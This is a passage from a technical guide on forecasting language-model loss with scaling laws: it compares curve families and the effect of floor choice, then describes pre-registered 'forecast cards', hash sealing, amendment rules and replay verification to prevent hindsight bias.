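The additive law assumes that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) tested this on 404 published training runs and found that the benefit of adding data changed with model size across the whole grid. Growing the model and the data together lowered the loss by more than the additive law allows. They added one exponent, k, to account for this interaction. Setting k to 1 gives back the additive law, and their fits gave values from 0.31 to 0.45.

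In *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) address the same problem with Farseer, in which the data exponent depends on model size. They chose the exponentials by fit rather than deriving them from theory. They estimated a separate data exponent and coefficient at each model size, then tried pairs of simple transformations (identity, logarithm, power) and kept the pair that left the smallest errors.

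The broken power law lets a curve change slope at several places. At break i, the constants eᵢ, gᵢ and sᵢ set the location, the change in slope and how gradual the change is. The formula can describe a loss that falls, rises and falls again, but if the last measured stretch is rising, it predicts that the loss will rise forever. The log-quadratic surface is easy to fit because it needs only linear regression, but it can also wrongly predict a rising loss. Fitted to the running ladder with compute as its one input, it passes within 0.03% of all four losses but forecasts 1.985 for the target, which is 1.5% too high. Beyond about 4×10^24 FLOPs, it predicts that loss rises with compute. A power law with no floor fits less well, within 1.5% at every rung, and forecasts 1.694.

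A ladder like this one cannot distinguish the additive law from Skaling. If every run splits its compute optimally between model size and data, both laws reduce to a power law with a floor, and Skaling only multiplies the compute exponent by k. Distinguishing them requires runs with too much or too little data for their model size.

A neural network can also replace the formula. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a network on randomly generated scaling curves to predict the rest of each curve from its beginning. Some of these curves are smooth, some have up to three breaks and some have an upward stretch. Given a real ladder, the network returns a probability distribution for the loss at larger scales. This method still requires choosing a family of curves, because someone has to decide how to generate the artificial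 ones, including how often they break and how steeply they fall. Lee and colleagues also never have the network predict a new break in a falling curve, because they consider such breaks too hard to predict. The reported uncertainty therefore leaves out these breaks, which would hurt a forecast most.

### Picking the floor that gives the answer

Even within one family of curves, the choice of floor can change the forecast substantially, as we saw earlier with the values 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. Much closer values are enough to change the forecast from the noiseless ladder.

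| Floor | Fitted α | Largest miss on the ladder | Forecast for the target | Compute needed for a loss of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.138 | 0.009 | 1.927 | 1.6×10^23 |
| 1.6 | 0.150 | 0.000 | 1.956 | 3.1×10^23 |
| 1.7 | 0.164 | 0.011 | 1.988 | 9.1×10^23 |

All three curves pass within 0.4% of every rung. The forecast changes smoothly with the floor, by about 0.003 for each 0.01, so the researcher can produce any forecast in this range by adjusting the floor. If the target finishes at 1.970, choosing a floor of about 1.64 afterward makes the forecast match. Estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss vary more, by nearly a factor of six.

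Real ladders behave the same way. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, fitted the additive law to four published ladders by the standard method, which starts a numerical search from a grid of initial guesses and keeps the best result. They then looked for other constants that fitted each ladder at least as well, and compared the predictions at 300 times the largest run's compute. The predicted compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 on one ladder and 146 on another.

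Part of that spread comes from poor searching. The standard method's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum, so many curves could match or beat it. Better searching reduces the spread but does not remove it. On an artificial ladder, two fits whose errors were both within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of 75. On the runs from Meta's Llama 3, a coarse grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than one of 3,125. The software settings are therefore part of the curve choice. A forecaster who fixes "the additive law" but not the solver and its starting points can still rerun the fit until they get an answer they like.

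A curve with a lower floor can also look similar over the same data if it falls more slowly. On Videau and colleagues' grid of 134 runs, the additive law put the floor at 1.75 and Skaling put it at 1.14. Their fitted constants give compute exponents of about 0.16 and 0.10, respectively, and the two curves look much alike within the range of the data. Videau and colleagues say that none of their runs is large enough to separate the slowly falling part from the floor. On the published runs, Skaling's floor came out at 0.03, which they do not take literally.

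Uncertainty about the loss floor can affect comparisons between two recipes less than it affects forecasts. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) fits loss curves to two designs for models that handle images and text, with only six runs per design over about a tenfold range of compute. To deal with the uncertain floor, it refits the curves over a grid of assumed floors. The exponents changed a lot, but on the combined image-and-text loss, the design without a separate image encoder had the higher exponent at every floor on the grid. A forecaster can publish the same kind of grid, but for a single number such as 1.956, it will mostly show how wide the range of possible values is.

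### The best of ten

Suppose ten forecasters work independently, and each one's error is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. The average size of an error is then 0.80σ. Suppose also that someone who knows the outcome publishes only the closest forecast. The chance that any one forecast lands within a small distance δ of the truth is about 0.8·δ/σ. For the closest of ten, δ is typically the distance at which this chance is about one in eleven, so the published error is only about 0.12σ. If σ is 3% of the loss, a method with a typical error of 2.4% appears to have an error of 0.35%, even though its forecasts are no more accurate.

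Real families gain less from this selection because they are all fitted to the same few runs, which makes their errors correlated. A loss that is low by chance at the top rung pulls every forecast in the same direction. If the ten forecasts share nine tenths of their variance, the best of them misses by about 0.40σ, so selection still halves the apparent error from 0.80σ. Averaging the ten forecasts without selecting among them would only cut the typical miss to 0.76σ.

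Correlated families also tend to err in the same direction. If every candidate forecasts too low, even the best one leaves an error that the reader can learn from. The floor is dangerous because changing it moves the forecast to either side of the truth.

### How well the newer laws do on held-out runs

The best published results for new families come from held-out splits. The table uses the additive law, fitted to the same runs, as the comparison.

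| Test | Runs predicted | New law's error | Additive law's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farseer, Li and colleagues | 6 runs outside the fitted grid | 0.50% | 2.68% |
| Skaling on the Farseer runs, Videau and colleagues | 112 most expensive runs | 0.60% | 2.34% |
| Skaling on the Farseer runs, Videau and colleagues | 7 runs beyond the grid in both size and data | 2.31% | 2.46% |
| Skaling on their own runs, Videau and colleagues | 3 runs at about 10^22 FLOPs | 0.70% | 5.17% |

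Farseer's most impressive result is its prediction for a model with 25.1 billion parameters, which was accurate to within 0.47% at more than ten times the scale of the fitted runs. Li and colleagues trained about 1,000 models for this work, using roughly 3 million GPU hours, and few forecasters will have such a large set of runs.

For the 112-run test, Videau and colleagues sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups by training tokens per parameter, held out the 8 runs in each group that used the most compute, and fitted every law once to the rest. Skaling's error was 0.60%, compared with 0.80% for Farseer's nine-constant formula and 0.99% for a plain power law with a floor fitted separately to each group, which is roughly what a laboratory with one recipe would do. For groups near the best balance of data and parameters, the plain power law had the lower error, at 0.77% compared with 0.88%.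 The coupled laws are most useful for predicting unbalanced runs, but target runs are rarely unbalanced.

Skaling's advantage over the additive law nearly disappears on the seven Farseer runs that lie furthest out. Fitting Skaling to a sparse selection of runs that used a tenth of the compute lowered its error on those seven from 2.31% to 1.51%. More data should not make a forecast worse, so differences of this size on seven runs are probably due to chance.

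When Videau and colleagues refitted Farseer's formula, its error on the same seven runs averaged 2.43% and varied widely depending on which runs they fitted. They tried several optimizers, including Li and colleagues' own procedure, without doing much better. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, got an error of about 0.7% with the formula on the tenth of the same collection that used the most compute. Li and colleagues got 0.50% with their own fit, but another team using the same formula and much the same data may get an error several times larger.

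Errors are larger on collections of models that were not designed for the purpose. In *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier*, Zhao and Ren (2026) remove the loss floor by working with the drops in loss between successive model sizes, much as in the three-run fits above, then use the result as the starting point for the full fit. Their hold-out error is 5.89% on Pythia, whose models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and 10.22% on the version trained on deduplicated text.

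*ScAn-Bench* tests the choice of runs and the choice of curve together. It is based on more than 1,000 trained language models and as many image-and-text models, and uses a statistical model to estimate the loss of any configuration in seconds. This made it possible to replay four ways of choosing which runs to train, each with two kinds of curve and ten random starts. For language models, the methods could train runs of up to 10^19 FLOPs and had to predict the loss at 20 times that compute.

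No combination of run selection and curve was best on both kinds of model. When an automatic search chose the runs, the additive law did much better on image-and-text models and a Kaplan-style power law did better on language models. The search also led to poor estimates of the best model size, because it concentrated on promising configurations and sampled the rest of the range thinly. The benchmark is too imprecise to make fine distinctions among good methods, since its estimates of language-model loss are typically off by 0.27, nearly the whole drop between the top two rungs of the running ladder. It provides sound evidence that the choice of runs and curve matters, but it doesn't show which choice a new laboratory should make.

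### The same few sets of runs

Most of these tests draw on the same data, because training a grid of models is expensive and researchers with a new formula usually test it on grids that others have released. Bryant and Liu fitted their formula, which has terms for too little capacity, too little training and overfitting, to five public sets, including the runs behind Hoffmann and colleagues' law, Porian and colleagues' runs and the Farseer collection. The Skaling paper used the Hoffmann and Farseer runs. Zhao and Ren also used Hoffmann's 245 runs, and McLeish and colleagues fitted a subset of them.

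Anyone who designs a new formula therefore knows how earlier formulas failed on the expensive runs. Videau and colleagues start from a map of the additive law's errors, which grow towards the corners of the grid, and design a formula that bends there. If the map included the runs they later held out, those runs influenced the choice of formula. For this reason, their own new grid gives better evidence, even with only three runs at the far end. The additive law did nearly as well as theirs on the original Hoffmann runs, so the size of the improvement depends on the data.

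Bryant and Liu report the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests, on nine data sets with two kinds of hold-out each. The two losses were on data sets they had built themselves. The count slightly overstates the evidence, because the two hold-outs on one of the public sets gave identical errors for every formula and so appear to be the same test. Bryant and Liu also refitted each formula to 200 random resamples of the fitted runs and reported that the wins were statistically significant. But all 200 refits were tested on the same held-out runs, so the significance test measures how stable a win is on that data set, not whether the same formula would win on a new one.

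They do fix two conventions that most papers leave vague. They filter each public set down to a single training recipe before fitting, and they define a run's loss as the lowest value at any checkpoint. The second suits data sets where models overfit, but a target run's lowest loss will look slightly better than its final loss, so the ladder and the target must follow the same rule.

### Three ways to commit

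A candidate set is the list of curve families, fixed in advance, from which the laboratory computes its forecast. The laboratory can commit to one family, to a weighted average of several, or to a rule that picks one using only runs below the cutoff. All three prevent it from choosing a family after seeing the results it is forecasting. They differ in accuracy, and the noisy ladder (3.64, 2.98, 2.62 and 2.30) illustrates some of the differences.

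| Commitment | Forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Power law with the floor estimated from the four runs | 2.01 | +2.9% |
| Equal weights on floors of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 | 1.949 | −0.3% |
| Whichever of those floors best predicts the top rung from the other three | 1.919 | −1.9% |

Committing to one curve family is the simplest option and leaves the least to argue about, but the forecast then depends entirely on one formula. If the floor is a free parameter, four runs of increasing size may be too few to fit that formula. Borrowing some constants from a similar model family can help. Choshen and colleagues found that three of the additive law's five constants explain nearly all the differences between model families, and in one family they predicted a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% from checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter one. The borrowed values must come from work published before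 the cutoff.

A weighted set does well in this table because its floors happen to be centered on the true value, which a real laboratory wouldn't know. In general, the average can't miss by more than its members do on average. The laboratory should choose the weights as carefully as the members. An equal-weight average of the power law with a floor of 1.6, the log-quadratic curve and the power law with no floor would forecast 1.88 even on the noiseless ladder, because the last of them is so far off. The laboratory should also remove families that predict impossible things, such as a negative floor or a loss that rises with compute, and state in advance how it will test for this.

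A selection rule can use the largest existing run as a stand-in for the future one. The laboratory hides that run, forecasts it from the smaller ones with each candidate method, and keeps the method with the smallest error. If it has trained enough model sizes, it can repeat the test with progressively higher cutoffs. Zhao and Ren recommend a check of this kind before allocating a large budget. Li and colleagues did something similar with Farseer, predicting models of 6.4 billion parameters from fits that included progressively larger models. The error fell from 0.60% when the fit stopped at 1.9 billion to 0.06% when it reached 5.4 billion. That is reassuring about the formula, but raising the cutoff also made the extrapolation much shorter.

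On the noisy ladder, the rule picks the wrong floor. From the three smaller runs, floors of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7 predict 2.298, 2.311 and 2.325 for the top rung, which measured 2.30. The rule picks 1.5 because its prediction is closest, but only by about 0.01, which is less than the noise in the runs. The rule can eliminate a bad family, such as the power law with no floor, which misses the top rung by about 5% even without noise, but it can't separate candidates that differ by less than the noise. It also tests a forecast over only one decade of compute, while the target is two decades away. The log-quadratic curve predicts the noiseless top rung to within 0.2% but is 1.5% off at the target.

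For a laboratory with only four runs, a sensible compromise is to use the held-back rung to discard families that fail badly, average the survivors with equal weights, and report the spread between them. Mlodozeniec and Frei go further, with a search that covers every possible set of constants within stated limits and returns the highest and lowest forecasts among all fits within a chosen tolerance of the best. The forecaster then has to choose only the family, the limits and the tolerance. The resulting interval may be too wide to be of much use, but narrowing it would require a choice that the data don't determine.

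## Writing the forecast card and sealing it

The laboratory in the running example has chosen its recipe, its eligible runs and its curves, but only its staff know when it made those choices. A forecast card is a dated record of a forecast and every choice behind it. It lets outsiders see what the forecasters fixed, when they fixed it and who signed the card.

Nobody seems to have published a "forecast card" template for scaling laws. The closest is the "forecast packet" that Costa recommends for dated forecasts of AI progress. Its six items are the target, the benchmark version and its link to earlier versions, the exact model and test setup, the data connecting the predictor to the outcome, the sources of those data, and a frozen plan for backtesting. Costa doesn't ask forecasters what they had already seen or when they fixed the forecast. The card shown here adds both questions and borrows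 the rest of its design from registration forms and checklists in other disciplines.

### Existing forms and checklists

Pre-registration means recording a plan of analysis before carrying it out. It is common in psychology, medicine and economics. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to machine learning with a two-phase form. Researchers complete phase A before training anything, specifying the outcome, data, any transformations, metrics and baselines. They complete phase B after finishing the model but before testing it. In phase B they describe the method, say whether they have ever accessed the test data, and report any changes to phase A. A laboratory can split a scaling forecast in a similar way, sealing its rules before it trains the ladder and its forecast after the ladder but before the target run.

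Hofman and colleagues tried the form on six PhD students, who each had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Several students needed reminders to commit to one plan and would probably have tried more than one otherwise. When asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, three of the six described steps that reused the test data. With six participants and no comparison group, the study can't show that the form improves predictions, but it shows how many choices researchers leave open without noticing.

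Epidemiologists have a 19-item checklist for reporting forecasts, called EPIFORGE. To develop it, Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*, had 46 panelists rate draft items from 1 to 10 and kept those that averaged 8 or more. Authors should state whether the forecast was prospective, in real time or retrospective, how they measured accuracy, which simpler model they compared it with, how far ahead it reached and why, and how uncertain it was. Pollett and colleagues also encourage a time-stamped version number. But EPIFORGE is a standard for writing papers, so authors can complete the checklist after the outcome is known.

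A checklist is easy to tick without thinking, so Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, ask researchers for arguments. Their "model info sheets" build on model cards, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2019 to describe a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups of people. On an info sheet, researchers argue that the test data played no part in training, that every input to the model is legitimate, and that the test cases represent what the scientific claim is about. For a scaling forecast, they would argue that nothing from after the cutoff entered the fit, that the forecasters could know every input before the target run, and that the target belongs to the same model family as the ladder. The formula that Sarkar and Baichoo tested would have failed the requirement on inputs, because nobody could know Σ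 before the new study.

Kapoor and Narayanan checked 12 papers on predicting civil wars. They found leaks in four, the only four that claimed complex models did better than older statistical methods. After corrections, that advantage nearly or completely disappeared. Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers alone. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an info sheet would have exposed the errors in all four papers, but they already knew about the errors when they made that judgment.

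In *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2024) suggest "forecasting model cards" that state the data, assumptions, conditions and variability of a forecast. *MERCI Cards* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models in high-stakes work, labels each field as a "choice", which needs a reason, a "derived" value, which comes from a calculation, or a "record", which is a fact such as a date. With these labels on a forecast card, a reader looking for leaks can concentrate on the choices.

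### The fields, and the reason for each

The card begins with the information cutoff, which needs a compute scale as well as a date. The laboratory could respect the date and still leak future information by copying the learning rate from someone else's run at 10^24 FLOPs.

Next, the forecasters state which results they had already seen. One of Hofman and colleagues' students pointed out that this is hard to do, because people absorb results from papers and earlier projects. Even an incomplete account is useful, since a reader can challenge a specific statement more easily than an omission.

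The card must describe the target run and recipe precisely enough for two people to agree on whether a finished run is the one forecast. It needs both the rule for which runs are eligible and a list of the runs that met it. In *Predict before you train*, for example, the rule admitted models below 10^19 FLOPs, but the largest budget in the fit was 3×10^18, so the forecast reached further beyond the data than the rule suggests. The card also needs the tuning budget at each scale, so that readers can tell whether the forecast is for a frozen recipe or for the best loss anyone could reach, and whether the laboratory searched harder at some scales than at others.

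The metric can decide whether a forecast looks good. In an example from Hofman and colleagues, a model that predicts whether a social media post will get at least 10 reposts can be right almost 100% of the time, because few posts do. A model that predicts the number of reposts from the same data explains only about 35% of the variation. The card therefore names the test set, its version, the scoring rule and the metric transformation. It also lists the candidate curves, their weights and any rule for discarding a curve.

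A forecast also needs an interval and an explanation of how the forecasters calculated it. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* describes a simulation in which standard 95% intervals held at all the tested scales beyond the fitted range only 61% of the time. Part of the shortfall may come from requiring every interval to hold at once, since three independent 95% intervals would all hold only 86% of the time. The paper proposes setting the interval's width from the fitted law's errors on data kept out of the fit, which requires more runs than a four-rung ladder provides.

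The baseline is the forecast to beat. Pollett and colleagues recommend a simple model, or a better published one if it exists, because almost anything can beat a weak baseline. On the scoring rule, *Prediction scoring of data-driven discoveries for reproducible research* (Smith, Zheng and Gelman, 2022) notes that researchers commonly judge registered predictions as right or wrong, depending on whether an effect is statistically significant. A laboratory that registers "the loss will fall" will nearly always be right. A numerical forecast with a numerical score is much easier to get wrong, so it is better evidence when it succeeds. The last two fields list the conditions that void the forecast and log any amendments.

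### A complete card

The measured losses on this card come from the noisy ladder. The laboratory, file names, dates and target size are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number, authors, dates | Card 1 of 1 for this target run, signed by the two people who fit the curves. We sealed the rules on 1 September 2026 and the forecast on 14 September. The target run starts on 21 September. |
| Information cutoff | 14 September 2026 and 10^21 FLOPs. |
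| Already seen | We have read published losses for other groups' larger models on other text. We have seen no result for this recipe above 10^21 FLOPs. |
| Target run and recipe | One run of 10^23 FLOPs, with 20 billion parameters and 833 billion tokens, using recipe file version 3. |
| Eligible runs | Final losses at 10^18, 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs, averaged over two seeds. Restart a diverged run once. If it diverges again, leave out the rung and say so. Results: 3.64, 2.98, 2.62, 2.30. |
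| Tuning budget | No search at any scale. The recipe sets the learning rate with a formula that we fitted in June to runs below 10^19 FLOPs. |
| Benchmark and metric | Average loss per token (natural logarithm) on held-out text file version 2, after the last update. No transformation. |
| Candidate set and weights | Power laws with floors of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7, and one with no floor. Drop any that misses the top rung by more than 2% when fitted to the other three. Equal weights for the rest. Result: we dropped the law with no floor, which missed by 4.5%. |
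| Forecast | 1.95, with a 90% interval from 1.88 to 2.02. |
| Baselines | 2.30, if the target does no better than the top rung. 2.01, from a single power law with its floor estimated from the ladder. |
| Scoring rule | Percentage error of the forecast and of each baseline, and whether the interval contains the final loss. |
| Void if | We change the architecture, optimizer, data or learning rate schedule after the start, change the batch size by more than 10%, or stop before 95% of the planned tokens. We will publish the loss anyway. |
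| Amendments | None as of 14 September. |

The three remaining curves give forecasts of 1.92, 1.95 and 1.98, which average 1.95. If the laboratory had set the discard threshold at 5%, the law with no floor would have stayed in and pulled the average down to 1.88. The laboratory should therefore seal the threshold with its other rules before it sees the ladder.

The interval combines three sources of error. Suppose single runs vary by about 1.4% with the seed, so that the average of two varies by 1%. Passing that noise through the rung weights gives an error of 0.017 in the forecast. The target's own seed adds 0.027, because the laboratory trains the target only once. The spread between the three curves adds 0.025. The square root of the sum of the squares is 0.041, so a 90% interval extends 1.645 × 0.041, or about 0.067, on each side of the forecast.

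This calculation assumes that the loss follows a power law all the way to the target and that the floor is near the range the laboratory chose. A floor of 1.8 would give a forecast of 2.02, at the top of the interval.

### Ways to seal it

Sealing a card makes any later change to it detectable. The simplest way is to publish the whole card before the target run, for example as an issue or a commit in a public code repository. Marin records all its experiments as public GitHub issues. Hofman and colleagues suggest committing the completed form to the project's own repository, which takes almost no extra work. However, a commit's date comes from the author's computer, and the author can change it. A date that someone else recorded is better evidence, such as the hosting company's record of when the issue appeared.

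Third-party registries like the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted provide such a date by time-stamping a submitted plan, which the author can publish immediately or keep private until later.

The third way is to publish only a hash of the card, a fingerprint like those Cieślak and Łubiński stored for their predictions. The common hash function SHA-256 produces a 64-character fingerprint however long the file is, and changing 1.95 to 1.96 in the file produces a completely different one. The laboratory posts the fingerprint before the run and the card afterwards, so anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches. In *Sealed Predictions*, George quotes an early example from January 2011, when a user of the forum LessWrong posted only the fingerprint of a prediction, partly to show later that the prediction had not been obvious only in hindsight.

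The sealed file needs to include a long random string. If it contains only a loss to two decimal places, a rival can hash every value from 1.50 to 2.50 and find the match in at most 101 tries. The hash function also has to be strong. Cryptopals' *Kelsey and Kohno's Nostradamus Attack*, a programming exercise, explains how to forge a sealed prediction of all 2,430 games in a baseball season when the function is weak. The LessWrong user relied on SHA-1, for which researchers have since produced different files with the same hash.

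A hash can also keep a forecast from influencing the run. Staff who know the forecast is 1.95 may intervene more readily when the loss seems to be heading for 2.05. If the forecasters share only the hash, staff don't know the forecast and can't adjust the run to match it.

### Ten sealed envelopes

A serious weakness of private sealing is that a laboratory can seal many forecasts and reveal only the most accurate. Suppose the laboratory divides its interval from 1.88 to 2.02 into ten equal slots and seals one card for the middle of each, from 1.887 to 2.013. If the target lands in the interval, one of the ten cards is within 0.007 of it, an error of at most 0.4%. The laboratory reveals that card and deletes the other nine. The card is authentic, its date is correct, and its forecast looks about as accurate as Marin's registered one, even though the laboratory could not predict the target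 any more precisely than its original interval.

Readers can detect this only if they know how many cards the laboratory sealed. The laboratory should therefore post every fingerprint to one public, numbered list, with the target run and a reveal date beside each, and count any card it doesn't open by that date as a miss. Ten cards for one target would then be visible before the run started. *MERCI Cards* similarly requires teams to issue a card for every iteration, including those they abandon, but does so to let colleagues see what they tried.

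A laboratory with dozens of sealed forecasts may not want to open them all. Under nocherry's *Commit-Reveal Protocol*, it opens a random sample. The laboratory sends the forecasts' fingerprints to a server that time-stamps them, and the next value from a public source of random numbers then determines which cards it must open. If it opens 10 of 40 this way, their average error is a fair estimate of the average for all 40.

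Neither method detects cards that the laboratory sealed under another name or in a private file. An outside body can reduce that risk by accepting only one card per target from each team, much as the testing center in Zurich held the Italian earthquake forecasts. For a single expensive run, the most convincing option is to publish the whole card under the laboratory's own name. A team could still publish contradictory cards, but the contradiction would be public.

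### Amendments during a long run

Large training runs rarely go exactly as planned, and the card has to describe the run that actually took place. The test for an amendment, as for any other choice, is whether the laboratory would have made it if the loss had been different.

Marin's 32-billion-parameter run had changes of both kinds. At update 18,500 Marin cut the batch from 8,192 sequences to 7,680, because it had gone from four groups of chips to three and the batch had to divide evenly among them. At update 21,010 it moved to other hardware and went back to 8,192. The available chips determined both batch changes, which affected about 1% of the run. A card for the original recipe could have remained valid after these changes, but not after Marin later added QK-Norm in response to the loss spikes.

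| Event in the running example | Ruling |
|---|---|
| A machine fails, and the laboratory restarts from the last checkpoint. | The card stands, with an entry in the log. |
| The laboratory loses some chips and cuts the batch size by 6%. | The card stands, with an entry in the log. |
| Gradients exceed a size stated in the recipe, and the laboratory lowers the cap as the recipe prescribes. | The card stands, with an entry in the log. |
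| Before the start, the budget shrinks, and the laboratory plans a run of 5×10^22 FLOPs. | The card stands. The same curves and weights now give 1.99. |
| The laboratory stops a run planned for 10^23 FLOPs at the halfway point. | The card is void. The learning rate has not finished falling, so the loss is higher than in a run planned at that length. |
| The loss spikes, and the laboratory changes the architecture. | The card is void. A new card can forecast the rest of the run. |

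Each log entry should give the date, the update number, the change, the reason for it and the most recent loss the team had seen. The loss matters because a run's early losses can predict its final one, so a team that makes a change 80% of the way through a run may already have a fairly good idea whether its forecast will miss.

The voiding conditions can become a leak. A laboratory that sees a miss coming could make a small change to the data, declare the card void and keep only its successes on the record. Promising to publish the measured loss even if the card is void removes most of the benefit, because readers can still compare it with the forecast of 1.95 and judge whether the change was large enough to explain the difference. Voided cards should also stay in the public count.

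An amendment never replaces the original forecast. If the laboratory finds a better curve before the run starts, it can add a second forecast with a new date and version number, and score both later. A forecast made partway through the run needs a new card with a new cutoff, and that card must list the target's early losses among what the forecasters had seen.

### Objections to registering in advance

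The most common complaint about registration is the work it takes. Two of Hofman and colleagues' six students mentioned the time and energy. For the target run in the example, completing the card might take a day, which is little for a run that costs $250,000, and the laboratory has to make most of those decisions anyway. But a research group that trains hundreds of small models a month would waste time writing a card for each. It makes more sense to reserve cards for forecasts that the group intends to publish or spend a large sum on. Registration also makes work for readers, who have to compare the finished paper with the card. Hofman and colleagues think this will require new habits among reviewers.

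The concern about secrecy is more serious. One student feared that registration would let others copy ideas, and a private registration or a hash prevents that until the reveal. Companies may not want to reveal the card at all. Costa found no published training compute for 19 of 27 closed systems, including every closed system from 2026 in his sample. A company could hash each field separately and reveal only the forecast, the interval and the voiding conditions. Readers could then check that the forecast came before the result, but not whether the recipe or the choice of runs contained a leak. It would be better for an outside auditor to read the full card in confidence, though readers would then have to trust the auditor.

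Some researchers worry that a fixed plan discourages learning. A student in the same study said it would limit creativity. Another student registered one way of filling in missing answers and later decided that a different one was better, but stuck to the plan. A forecaster in that position can end up publishing a number they no longer believe, and adding a second, later forecast to the card reduces this problem. Smith and colleagues respond to the general worry by saying that registration doesn't rule out further exploration. After the target run finishes, the laboratory can refit its curves however it likes and learn from the forecast's error, as long as it calls the new fit a reconstruction.

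A student noted that a motivated researcher could register a plan, depart from it and hope that nobody notices, and a forecast card alone can't rule this out. Hofman and colleagues add that the people who register may be the ones who were already careful, so a good record among registered forecasts wouldn't prove that registration caused it. Kapoor and Narayanan note that nobody can verify their info sheets without the code, the data and the computing environment. The same is true of a forecast card, so the laboratory has to store the fitting script and the ladder losses with it. Someone else can then rerun the procedure and check whether it gives 1.95.

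## Verifying a forecast by replay

Replay verification means rerunning the recorded procedure on the recorded inputs to check that it yields the recorded forecast. For the card in the running example, an outside auditor should get 1.95, with an interval from 1.88 to 2.02, without the laboratory's help. The check takes little compute because it involves no new training.

### The procedure, step by step

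1. Obtain a copy of the run logs as they stood at the cutoff, 14 September 2026. The copy should come from an archive that the laboratory can't edit, or match a hash that the laboratory published at the time.
2. Rebuild the list of eligible runs by applying the card's rule to this snapshot, before looking at the card's own list. The card averages two seeds at each of the four scales, so the rule should admit eight runs, which give four average losses.
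3. Rerun the fit with the recorded code, software versions and random seeds.
4. Compare the result with the card, including the intermediate numbers. The three surviving curves should give 1.92, 1.95 and 1.98, and the law with no floor should miss the top rung by 4.5%. Two mistakes can cancel out in an average, but they will rarely cancel out everywhere.
5. Switch to the full, present-day logs, replace every outcome beyond the cutoff with random numbers, and run the procedure again. The forecast should not move.

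The fifth step, the scrambled-future test, checks whether the code would use future results. The first four steps can't show this because the snapshot contains none. Suppose the target run has since finished at 1.98. The card's rule is to drop any curve that misses the top rung by more than 2%, and the script treats the largest scale in the file as the top rung. In the snapshot, the top rung is 10^21 FLOPs, and the forecast is 1.95. In today's file, the top rung is the target run itself, at 10^23 FLOPs. The script now also drops the curve with a floor of 1.5, because its forecast of 1.92 misses the target's result by 3%, and averages the other two to get 1.965. Using the target's result has cut the forecast's error from 1.5% to 0.8%.

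If a random loss replaces 1.98, the script usually keeps a different set of curves and the forecast changes. With random losses drawn uniformly between 1.8 and 2.2, a single draw would leave the forecast unchanged about 4% of the time, so the auditor should repeat the test with many draws. This matters most for a replayed forecast, which has no earlier card to compare with.

The scrambling has to cover more than final losses. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) disclose a leak in their own benchmark, which shows forecasters the first 20% of a training run with its settings and asks them to predict the rest. For 232 runs, the settings included the shape of the learning rate schedule, which software had inferred from the complete log. When the log is cut off at 20%, the same software infers a different shape for 118 of them. In those runs, forecasters saw a setting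 that depended on the later part of the log, even though they saw no future losses. Scrambling everything after the 20% mark would have exposed this.

### What each failure means

| What the auditor finds | Likely causes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| A run in the fit is missing from the snapshot. | The run finished after the cutoff, or the laboratory lost its log. | A late run is a leak. With a lost log, nobody can verify the forecast. |
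| A loss in today's log differs from the snapshot. | Someone corrected or re-evaluated the run. | Use the old value, and report how far the new one would move the forecast. |
| No rule produces the card's list of runs. | Someone chose runs by hand, or the card omits a condition. | Treat the forecast as a reconstruction unless a dated record explains the list. |
| The same runs give a different forecast. | The code, a software version or a seed has changed. | The card is incomplete, but this is not evidence of a leak. |
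| The forecast moves when the future is scrambled. | The code reads something from beyond the cutoff. | The forecast has a leak, however small the movement. |

Corrections made in good faith can change the replayed forecast. If the laboratory re-evaluates the two runs on its top rung and their average loss drops from 2.30 to 2.27, the curve with a floor of 1.7 misses the top rung by 2.4% and the rule drops it. The forecast then falls from 1.95 to 1.91, and an auditor who used the corrected logs would wrongly conclude that the card's number was false. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) mention a financial example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. In 2002 Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many databases no longer hold the original figures.

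### What a successful replay leaves open

Suppose the target run finishes at a loss of 1.96, and a researcher who knows this types a floor of 1.64 into the fitting script. The script reads only the four ladder losses and returns 1.961. The run list follows from the rule, the rerun gives the same forecast, and replacing the target's loss with a random number doesn't change it. These checks miss the leak, which is in the floor the researcher chose after seeing the target's loss.

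Replay can prove that a computation used only permitted inputs, but it can't show whether the people who designed the computation had already seen the outcome, or how many other scripts they tried first. A retrospective forecast therefore ranks below a prospective one even if its replay passes every check. For a prospective forecast, replay adds evidence that the sealed number came from the stated procedure, and the date on the card shows that the number was sealed before the outcome was known.

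Repeated replay also makes a test less reliable. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting software, tests its system on 1,907 resolved questions, using a frozen copy of the web. Its *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026) reports that one pass takes hours, compared with months for a live tournament, and costs about $2,000. The company found that rankings from these replays track rankings on live questions. It still treats live tournaments as the definitive test, because a team can overfit a benchmark it keeps using to improve its system.

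### Moving the cutoff upward

In a rolling replay, the auditor starts with a low cutoff, forecasts the next scale, then raises the cutoff and repeats, using the same frozen procedure each time. One ladder gives several forecast errors this way. These are the results for the running ladder, with the two seeds at each rung averaged and equal weights on floors of 1.5, 1.6 and 1.7.

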